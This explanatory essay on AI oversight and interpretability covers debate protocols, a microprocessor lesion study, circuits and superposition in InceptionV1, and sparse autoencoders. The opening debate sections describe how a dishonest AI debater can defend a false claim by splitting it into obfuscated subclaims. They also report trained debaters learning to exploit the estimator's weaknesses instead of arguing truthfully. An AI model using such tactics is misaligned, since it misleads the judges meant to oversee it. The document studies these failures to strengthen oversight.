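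Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers from 2 to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but they can't tell which because they don't know roughly where the factor is. The honest debater has to guess, and the dishonest one splits the chosen range again. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the honest debater will guess correctly in all of the first twenty rounds in only about one debate in a million. In the rest, the judge ends up checking a claim that is true.

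Explaining this to the judge may not help, because a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument. The sound argument consists of a proof that the test for primes is reliable and the result that RSA-2048 fails the test. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain a mistake, though he can't say where. In both debates the judge hears that a long argument has a flaw somewhere, looks at one step, and finds nothing wrong with it.

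Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is better evidence that it has none. The physics debates worried them more. They could construct what they call obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every claim. The honest arguments were also long, and one had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

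They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, only the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first is false, because logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. The debater can split each claim again with a new statement, without knowing which claim is false, and each split halves the chance that any particular claim is false.

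### A hundred steps that are each 99% reliable

Suppose each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable. People can rarely judge a step that precisely. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

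When errors are not independent, a judge who knows that each of the 100 steps has a 99% chance of being sound still can't tell whether to trust the conclusion. If a debater has hidden exactly one flaw in a randomly chosen step, each step has a 99% chance of being sound, but the argument as a whole is certain to be flawed. If instead all the steps rely on one measurement that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong, the whole argument is 99% reliable.

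Random spot checks are unlikely to find a single flawed step in a long argument. Checking ten steps out of 100 finds a lone flaw 10% of the time, but finds at least one flaw about 90% of the time if twenty steps are flawed. Random checking is therefore useful for arguments that fail only if many steps are wrong, and for arguments short enough to check almost completely.

The first debater could instead write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the opponent could look for an error in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the whole argument may be too long to write. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person. The whole argument then has a million steps, while a debate that expands only the disputed step needs 2,000. But an opponent who can't tell which of the first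 1,000 steps is wrong has to expand them all, which again takes about a million steps.

### Making the author find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the second debater doesn't have to find the flaw in the first debater's argument. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, states how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on that subclaim, and continue until a person judges the last one. In each round, Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

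Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges, with a subclaim for each range that it contains no factor. Bob thinks her main claim is false but doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. The rules also ask him how likely combinations of subclaims are, so he can add that exactly one is false, which makes his estimates consistent with his view of the main claim. To score well, Alice has to find the one range for which 99% is badly wrong, which requires knowing where the factor is. If she picks a range at random, it almost certainly contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point.

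An honest Alice can still win. Suppose her claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 20%. She divides it into subclaims that she knows to be true. If Bob finds them probable, those estimates contradict his 20%, and she scores points. If he calls some of them improbable, she continues with the one he is most wrong about. He can't keep calling true claims improbable forever, because a person judges the last one. Later rounds are worth more points, so Alice's gain when Bob contradicts himself, or the judge contradicts him, outweighs any earlier losses.

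The main theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps the average gains from dishonesty small without needing much more computing power than she does. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find this Bob, because constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The bound on the computing power he needs also includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim in a step, which makes 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Alice would therefore have to split her range into a few parts at a time, over several steps, to reach her 100 ranges.

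### Which arguments are stable enough

The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if her argument is stable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define using a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors are related. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any one subclaim.

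In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 600 studies, 400 are favourable, and removing the majority requires reversing 100 of them. If those 100 are chosen at random, each favourable study has a ¼ probability of being reversed, but the majority disappears with probability 1, so ρ is 4.

An argument that needs all 100 of its steps is much more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong but the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. In training, the number of debates it takes to get a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and about a million when ρ is 100.

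The condition therefore excludes long arguments that need every step, such as most mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds without stability, but an honest Alice whose only argument is unstable can lose even when both debaters know she is right.

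Adding evidence may make an argument more stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim. Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is independent, because twenty studies that all used the same faulty blood test would be little better than one.

Stability was hard to define correctly. An early version of the paper used a definition that left an error in the main theorem. Three other researchers found the error, corrected it and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

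It is also uncertain whether AI systems would learn to play these roles well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a language model as prover and estimator. The copies debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, with more capable models in place of the human judge. Training led to strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, rather than to truthful arguments. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training finds, and they argue that the models' size was not the only problem. But the models had only about a billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. Such small models may have been unable to divide a question sensibly, so the result is weak evidence about how larger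 ones would do.

Commenting on the summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it solved the examples from 2020. She would like a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. They would know where to look in the proof that a test for primes is reliable, because their mathematical concepts let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. But they wouldn't know which of the 100 ranges to check, because they know of nothing that distinguishes the range with the factor from the other 99.

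## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Researchers who study a brain or a neural network have to find its parts, rather than choose them as people do when they divide up an argument about physics. They usually can't check whether they have found the right ones. They can check with a microprocessor, the chip that runs a computer's programs, because engineers designed it in parts and know what each part does. The MOS 6502, a chip from 1975 with 3,510 transistors that act as switches, is a well-studied example. It ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console.

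### From transistors to a processor

Engineers write a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. A transistor lets current through when its control wire is at 1 and blocks it when the wire is at 0.

A few transistors make a logic gate, which turns one or more of these values into another. A NAND gate has two transistors, one after the other, between the output wire and the ground, and a component that holds the output at 1 unless current can drain away. Current reaches the ground only if both transistors are on, so the output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

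Five NAND gates can add two binary digits, A and B. Because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, the circuit has to produce a sum digit and a digit to carry:

N = NAND(A, B)
P = NAND(A, N)
Q = NAND(B, N)
sum = NAND(P, Q)
carry = NAND(N, N)

| A | B | N | P | Q | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

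For longer numbers, every column after the first must also add the digit carried from the previous column. Two copies of the circuit can do this: one adds A and B, and the other adds the carried digit to the result. The column carries 1 if either copy does. With redundant gates removed, each of these columns needs nine gates. The first column needs five, so an adder for eight-digit binary numbers needs 5 + 7 × 9 = 68 gates. Real chips often use more compact designs than this textbook one.

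Once the adder works, the engineer can use it without thinking about its gates. The processor also has a decoder and registers, which each store eight binary digits. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and the decoder switches on the parts that the instruction needs. To add the numbers in two registers, the processor sends both to the adder and stores the sum in a register. A game might add points to a score this way.

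### Breaking one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether the methods of brain research would reveal this hierarchy, which students of electrical engineering learn. They used a simulation based on the work of a team that had stripped several chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the transistors connect. The simulation gives the state of every transistor at every moment and can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing.

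Brain researchers often study what a person or animal can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by keeping it switched on, and recorded whether each game still drew its first picture. The damage had no effect for 1,565 transistors. It stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186.

Calling one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading, as the five-gate circuit shows. Suppose the transistor for B in the first gate is stuck on. N is then 0 whenever A is 1, so the circuit calculates 1 + 0 as 2 but still gets the other three sums right. If this circuit handles the first column of an adder, the adder's answer is wrong only when the first number is odd and the second is even. It gives 8 for 3 + 4, but 7 for 4 + 3. A game that needs such a sum before its first picture may fail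 to start, while the other two games start normally.

Donkey Kong needs this transistor, but the transistor's function in every program is to supply one input of a NAND gate. Someone who knows that function can work out which sums will go wrong in a fourth game, while knowing only that Donkey Kong failed gives no reason to suspect that the fault involves addition. Jonas calls the gulf between these two kinds of knowledge "incredibly vast", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*.

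The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect are not necessarily useless either. Some may do work that none of the games needed before the first picture. If two parts can do the same job, removing just one changes nothing, so a study that removed each part on its own would miss both. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that damage in one place can affect distant parts, even those with no direct connection to it, which makes it hard to tell what the damaged element contributed.

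### Looking for patterns in the activity

Jonas and Kording also recorded the transistors' activity without damaging them. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, as some neurons do. But none of the five transistors they show as examples is directly involved in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording think the pattern probably reflects different stages of the game.

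The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves. These rhythms were a by-product of the computation and revealed little about it.

Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. Jonas and Kording used it and correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running the game Pitfall.

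Jonas and Kording then looked for six patterns that together account for most of the transistors' activity, and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the patterns matched the clock, a regular pulse that synchronizes the parts of the chip. Another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are real parts of the design, but the researchers could recognize them only because they already knew what the 25 signals did.

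The wiring was more informative. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), the same two researchers had grouped the transistors around three registers by their positions and connections. Engineers would recognize some of the groups, such as transistors that store a digit and transistors that mostly invert a signal. But knowing these types is far from enough to explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

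Lack of data was not the problem. The simulation already predicted every voltage, but it did so one transistor at a time, and no person can follow 3,510 transistors at once.

### When parts can be studied separately

An engineer can study the adder without thinking about the rest of the chip. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained when this works. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

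His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. A few hours later, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. A few days later, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. To predict what happens in a room during the first few hours, one can ignore the other rooms. After that, one thermometer per room is enough, because a room affects the others only through its average temperature, which is its interface.

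The parts of a chip have few connections, though they don't interact weakly in the same sense, since a single wrong digit can ruin a program. Only 25 wires join the 68-gate adder to the rest of a chip: 16 for the two numbers, eight for the sum and one for the final carry. The clock is an exception because it connects to almost everything. Simon allowed for such exceptions, noting that in an economy most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them.

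Simon also argued that complex systems form much faster if stable parts can combine to make them. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable piece, ten such pieces into a larger one, and ten of those into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the piece he is working on.

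Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch in only about one attempt in 23,000, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. Hora has to complete 111 pieces, but finishes each at the first attempt about 90% of the time. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, which is too high because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use ten. Tempus actually needs an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. The volunteers who programmed in ten-minute turns were in a similar position to Tempus whenever a turn ended with nothing finished.

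Partial results also make an answer easier to find. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each has 10²⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can open the safe after about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Testing whether a whole game starts gives no such partial result, because the outcome depends on many parts at once. Testing the adder alone would give one, but somebody first has to know which transistors make up the adder.

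### Would better experiments have worked?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, objected that ten seconds of a game with no player is hardly behaviour. They thought that even recording a whole game and analysing it better would not have been enough, because the researchers would still have had no hypothesis to test. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how the score changes and how the figures respond to the joystick, and then ask how the chip makes this happen.

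Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the circuitry barn owls use to locate sounds in the dark without a hypothesis Lloyd Jeffress proposed in 1948. He suggested that a brain could locate sounds by delaying the signals from the two ears by different amounts and detecting when they coincide. Researchers later found such delays and detectors in barn owls. But gerbils locate sounds by a different method, so knowing the task isn't enough to tell how a brain performs it.

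Their advice may suit brains better than it suits the 6502. The rules of Donkey Kong are in the program, and the same chip can run any other program written for it, so no part of the chip is specifically for handling barrels. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski made a related point, telling Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". In a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", and the connections change with every new thing learned. Brains also have far more backup circuits than a microprocessor.

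Jonas and Kording agreed that the games were a poor choice for isolating a function. Damaging single transistors would have revealed more if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. They used games partly because brain researchers can't run a program of their choice on an animal. They also thought it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have searched for one. Methods designed to find parts within parts would, they thought, have helped too. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that Jonas and Kording lacked a theory of which structures do what.

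Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests testing each module separately and then using the wiring diagram to combine the results. This might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer, but it requires knowing the modules first. Nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy comparable to a microprocessor's, and the same doubt applies to artificial neural networks.

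### Later attempts to recover a chip's structure

Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the 6502 in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. At 320 moments in Donkey Kong, they disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. They then trained a neural network to predict these effects from recordings of the undisturbed chip, and tested it on transistors left out of the training data.

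The network ranked pairs of transistors by how likely one was to affect the other. Its average precision was 0.48, where 1 means that all the true links come first. None of the older methods scored above 0.13. Without further training, the network scored 0.44 on Pitfall and 0.49 on Space Invaders.

This is a large improvement, but it recovers links between pairs of transistors, not adders or registers. Training also required experiments on thousands of known pairs, which would be hard to do in a brain. The links also change over time. One transistor connected to the clock affected many others at one moment and only a few at another, so a map of the links at a single moment doesn't show where one part ends and another begins.

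Knowing how engineers build chips makes the task easier. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a list of a chip's gates and their connections. For each group of registers, a program traces the inputs back to the registers that feed them and treats the gates in between as one part. AI agents rewrite each part in a more readable form, and another program proves that the new version does the same thing as the original. For the eight-column adder, this could replace 68 gates with "A + B". The method relies on knowing in advance which gates the chip contains and that registers are good places to divide it.

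A correct list of gates already predicts everything a circuit does, so *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents tasks they can't solve by copying the list. In one task, an agent has to find eight faults by comparing a circuit with its specification. The agent initially used 33% of its actions to analyse the circuit's structure and passed in 6 of 9 runs. After the researchers shortened the instructions and told it to treat the circuit as a black box, it used 2% of its actions for this analysis and passed in 3 of 5 runs. With so few runs, only a very large difference in the pass rate would have shown up, but the agent could evidently find the faults with little analysis of the circuit's structure.

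*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to know what a circuit is for. AI agents had to rebuild 18 circuits by experimenting with the inputs and outputs, without seeing inside. In half of the 432 trials, the researchers told the agents the circuit's purpose and the role of each connection. The agents succeeded fully in 14.8% of these trials and in 12.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average test score was 30.9% with this information and 24.6% without it. These results may understate how much a hypothesis helps, because the circuits came from published designs of familiar kinds, such as image decoders and motor controllers, and agents that were not told the purpose could sometimes have guessed it.

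## An image classifier: how wheels and windows become a car

Jonas and Kording thought that knowing processors contain adders would have helped them. People who look inside an image classifier start with similar hints, because they know what cars and dogs look like. A network that recognizes cars might well contain something that responds to wheels.

InceptionV1, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them breeds of dog. Each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the photograph, so a neuron that responds to wheels does so wherever they appear, and its activations form a rough map of where the wheels are. A neuron in the next layer takes input from a small patch of each neuron's map, often five positions by five, with a separate weight for each position. The weights that connect two neurons therefore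 form a small grid.

### Features and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying InceptionV1 one tiny piece at a time, as early biologists studied tissue under the microscope. At the time, most researchers who tried to explain networks were looking for a simple account of a whole network's behaviour. Olah's team made three claims: people can understand the features that networks represent, they can also understand the circuits that connect these features, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The team called the claims speculative and compared them to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

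Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as the first neuron's activation plus half of the second's. A feature may correspond to just one neuron.

To find out what a neuron responds to, the researchers collected photographs that activate it. They also computed an image that activates it as strongly as possible by repeatedly adjusting the pixels. Some of the features they found, such as floppy ears, are easy to guess, but others are not. One family of neurons responds to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which puzzled the researchers until they realized that this pattern often marks the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

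### The car detector

A layer called mixed4c, somewhat past the middle of the network, contains a neuron that detects cars. It takes input from earlier neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights for windows are positive near the top of the grid, and those for wheels are positive near the bottom.

A simplified version with invented weights shows why the positions matter. Suppose the grid has only two positions:

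| Input | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Car body | 1 | 1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

If windows have an activation of 3 at the top of a photograph, wheels have 3 at the bottom and car body has 2 in both places, the sum is 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16. If the car is upside down, the windows are at the bottom and the wheels are at the top, so the sum is −3 − 3 + 2 + 2 = −2. The neuron's rule replaces this with 0, so the neuron does not respond to the same three parts in the wrong arrangement.

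This looks a lot like an intermediate definition. Someone who knows which inputs stand for windows and wheels can read the weights as "windows above wheels" without knowing how the network detects either.

The network also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right, much as the definition of "parent" covers fathers and mothers. In the layers before them, one set of neurons detects left-facing heads and another detects right-facing heads, and each set suppresses the other. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports a test of this interpretation, in which removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right. The researchers knew beforehand which photographs should cause trouble, so this result is more specific than finding that a chip with a broken transistor can't run Donkey Kong.

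### Cars stored in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own. They call this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. The network could already tell cars from dogs, since the previous layer had a neuron for cars. The researchers think it mixes the features to save neurons.

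For example, four neurons (A, B, C and D) can represent four features if each feature has its own neuron. If each feature instead activates a different pair of neurons, they can represent six, one for each possible pair. With 100 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs. If a car activates A and B, a later neuron can detect cars by adding A and B and subtracting 1. A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while any other single feature activates at most one of the two and gives 0 or less.

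The scheme fails when several features occur together. If a collie activates A and C and a kettle activates B and D, then a photograph of a collie next to a kettle activates all four neurons, and the later neuron responds as if the photograph showed a car. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely appear together. Cars and dogs usually appear separately, but a dog leaning out of a car window might cause confusion.

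Real networks can represent each feature as a pattern of many neurons active at different strengths, which lets them represent far more features. A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Features in these directions interfere only slightly.

The comparison with an intermediate definition fails at this point. In a proof, "triadic" always means the same thing, and any step that relies on it contains the word. In the layer after the car detector, no single neuron means "car". A weight from one of the dog neurons to a later neuron may be there because of dogs, cars or both, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Another neuron, further on, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them combines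 25 possible links between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. Superposition reduces the number of neurons needed but makes the network harder to understand, whereas a definition makes a proof easier to follow.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most thorough test of whether people can read a circuit concerns curves, which are simpler than cars. The fifth layer, mixed3b, contains ten neurons that each respond to curves in a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first checked that these neurons detect curves.

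One of the ten neurons is active in 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He labelled each as a curve in the right orientation, an imperfect curve, a curve in the wrong orientation or something else. Strong activations matched the curves well. But weak activations are much more common, and the images that cause them are more mixed. When the team weighted images by how much they contribute to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%.

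Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors. After looking at so many curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was there. Pictures of what had activated the neuron often revealed a faint curve he had missed. But the team made those pictures from the features of the previous layer, which include simpler curve detectors, so the pictures might be biased towards showing curves.

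Drawings avoid this problem, because the person who draws a curve knows its orientation. Drawn curves in the right orientation raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average. Changes in colour and brightness had little effect on the neurons, but barely visible changes in a curve's shape could shift their activations by several standard deviations.

The weights show how the neurons detect curves. The layer before mixed3b has simpler curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that, in the grid of weights from one of these to a mixed3b neuron of the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. The neuron adds up evidence that, at each point along the arc, a small piece of curve runs in the right direction. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The researchers followed the connections back to the first layer,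 which detects edges at particular angles. The network combines edges into lines, lines into simple curves, and lines and simple curves into the curves that mixed3b detects.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then tried to build the circuit themselves. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes an artificial version with hundreds of neurons in five layers, whose weights come from a small program they wrote, not from training. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the artificial version has about 50,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights, and its author set them without looking at the original network. When the team showed both versions the same drawn curves, the handmade neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of sizes and orientations.

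Nobody can choose 50,000 weights one by one and understand each choice. The task was manageable because the ten detectors are rotated copies of nearly the same design, as are many of the neurons that feed them. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces the amount to explain about fifty-fold, to roughly that of 1,000 separate weights.

This is good evidence that the researchers understood the main algorithm. If labels such as "line" and "curve" had been wrong, they could not have used them to build a working copy. But unlike the original, the copy did not work well with varied colours and textures, so some of the weights it left out must matter. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights in the original whose role they don't understand. Matching responses to drawings is also a weaker result than replacing the original neurons without affecting how the network classifies photographs.

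### Explanations that depend on earlier explanations

Explaining the car detector depends on knowing that its inputs respond to windows and wheels. Explaining the wheel detector requires knowing what its own inputs respond to, and so on down to the first layer, whose inputs are the colours of pixels. Olah compares the task to reading a program whose variable names have been removed, since the neurons have to be understood before the weights can be.

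Many paths through the network pass through the same neurons, so once a neuron has been explained and named, its explanation can be reused on every path. Without names, tracing the car detector back through seven layers along every path would take ten million explanations for the first layer alone, if every neuron depended on ten in the layer before. InceptionV1 has only about 10,000 neurons in total, so explaining each one once would take far fewer. Superposition raises that number, because a neuron with several meanings needs a separate explanation for each.

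A wrong label also affects every explanation that uses it. One neuron in the layer after the curve detectors seems to respond to upward-facing curves, with odd extra responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle. Someone who had labelled it "curve" would be puzzled by any later neuron that used it to recognize crockery.

In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. He added that nobody yet understood any non-trivial network as a whole. In the curve study, Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons, but they spent months and concluded that a complete account would take a book.

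Those ten neurons are a thousandth of the network. If the others also came in groups of ten, a team that spent three months on each group would need 250 years for the whole network. At a week per group, it would need about 19. Both estimates are rough, because later neurons represent more complicated things and are probably harder to understand, but a team would get faster with practice. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that this is usually possible with other groups too. The months went into details and ruling out other explanations, so how long the work takes depends mostly on how sure one needs to be.

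Some people doubt that even a finished catalogue would help. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argued in 2020 that a map of a program's parts is not enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. The paper replies that researchers can choose larger parts, such as circuits or patterns of activation. This worked for the curve detectors because one design explained hundreds of neurons. It will work less well where the parts have less in common.

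### Finding features that no neuron represents

Superposition held up this work until researchers found a way to look for patterns spread over many neurons. They first used it on language models, whose features can be traced from one layer to the next in a similar way. The tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to describe the activations of a layer as a sum of a few patterns from a long list:

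x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of the layer's activations and b is a constant. Each d is a pattern, or direction, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training aims to keep the sum close to x and the values of f small, and the second aim pushes most of those values to zero. In the example with four neurons, a sparse autoencoder with six patterns could learn the six pairs. It would then describe a car by one pattern, "A and B together", instead of two active neurons. The learned patterns come without labels, so people still have to work out what each one means.

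In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. In mixed3b, the list had eight patterns for every neuron studied. The ten curve neurons leave gaps between some orientations, and several of the new features fill them. One neuron in the layer had seemed to respond to curves in two very different orientations. The sparse autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on f, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that it came from a flaw in the method.

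Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic test. InceptionV1 divides many of its layers into parallel branches, and Gorton studied one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a single branch. A later check of the whole mixed3b layer found that no feature did so entirely, although curve detectors came closer than most. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the method to the middle layers, including the one with the car detector, and found that certain branches specialize there as well.

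Two years after Gorton's report, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argued in *Structuring Sparsity* that the neurons and the new features are both fragments of a single thing. A curve can face any direction, but each pattern in an ordinary sparse autoencoder can only become stronger or weaker, so the autoencoder has to divide the full circle of orientations into slices and use a separate pattern for each. Fel's team grouped the patterns into blocks. Their method selects a few blocks and lets the patterns within each block combine freely. The overall strength of a block's activity then shows whether a curve is present, and the combination of patterns shows which way it faces.

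A single block covered all curve orientations in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues drew curves at every angle and broke the block's response down into repeating waves. A wave that repeats once per full turn accounted for 59% of the variation, one that repeats twice for 18%, and one that repeats three times for 12%. The second wave has the same value for curves that face opposite ways. According to Fel and colleagues, this explains why some curve neurons respond to both.

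They also tested the method on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. It recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They had generated the data to fit the assumption behind their method, so the test shows only that it works if the assumption holds. In InceptionV1 the assumption seems reasonable for curves, since orientation is continuous, but it is less obvious that "car" should have this kind of structure.

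The handmade circuit is still correct under the new description, because the weights still turn lines into curves in the same way. But "curve facing 40 degrees" is now a position within a part, not a separate part, even though people had studied these neurons more closely than almost any others in the network.

### Circuits in other networks

Researchers have also partly automated the search for circuits. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a program that removes the connections that matter least for one category. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, the median category needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the original score. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so even 5% is far too many to read. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) looked for many smaller circuits instead. They found 20 for one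 photograph in a network called ResNet50, but a person still has to work out what each circuit does.

The work would go faster if explanations carried over from one network to another, as the third claim in *Zoom In* suggests. The evidence in 2020 was anecdotal. The same few simple features, including curve detectors, had turned up in several networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) adds a harder case, because a vision transformer's design differs greatly from InceptionV1's. It cuts a photograph into patches and lets distant patches exchange information from the start. Yet in the transformer that the paper examined, contrasts between colours combine into a line detector, lines into a curve detector, and lines and curves into a detector for the upper halves of round shapes. A person who had studied the curve circuit in InceptionV1 would recognize most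 of this. However, edges and curves occur in almost every photograph, so detecting them is useful in any network trained on photographs. The features in later layers may have much less in common.

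## A small network that does modular addition: how complete an explanation can be

Nobody can explain all of the curve detectors' weights. Researchers have come closer to fully explaining a network that only adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. This is addition modulo 12. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

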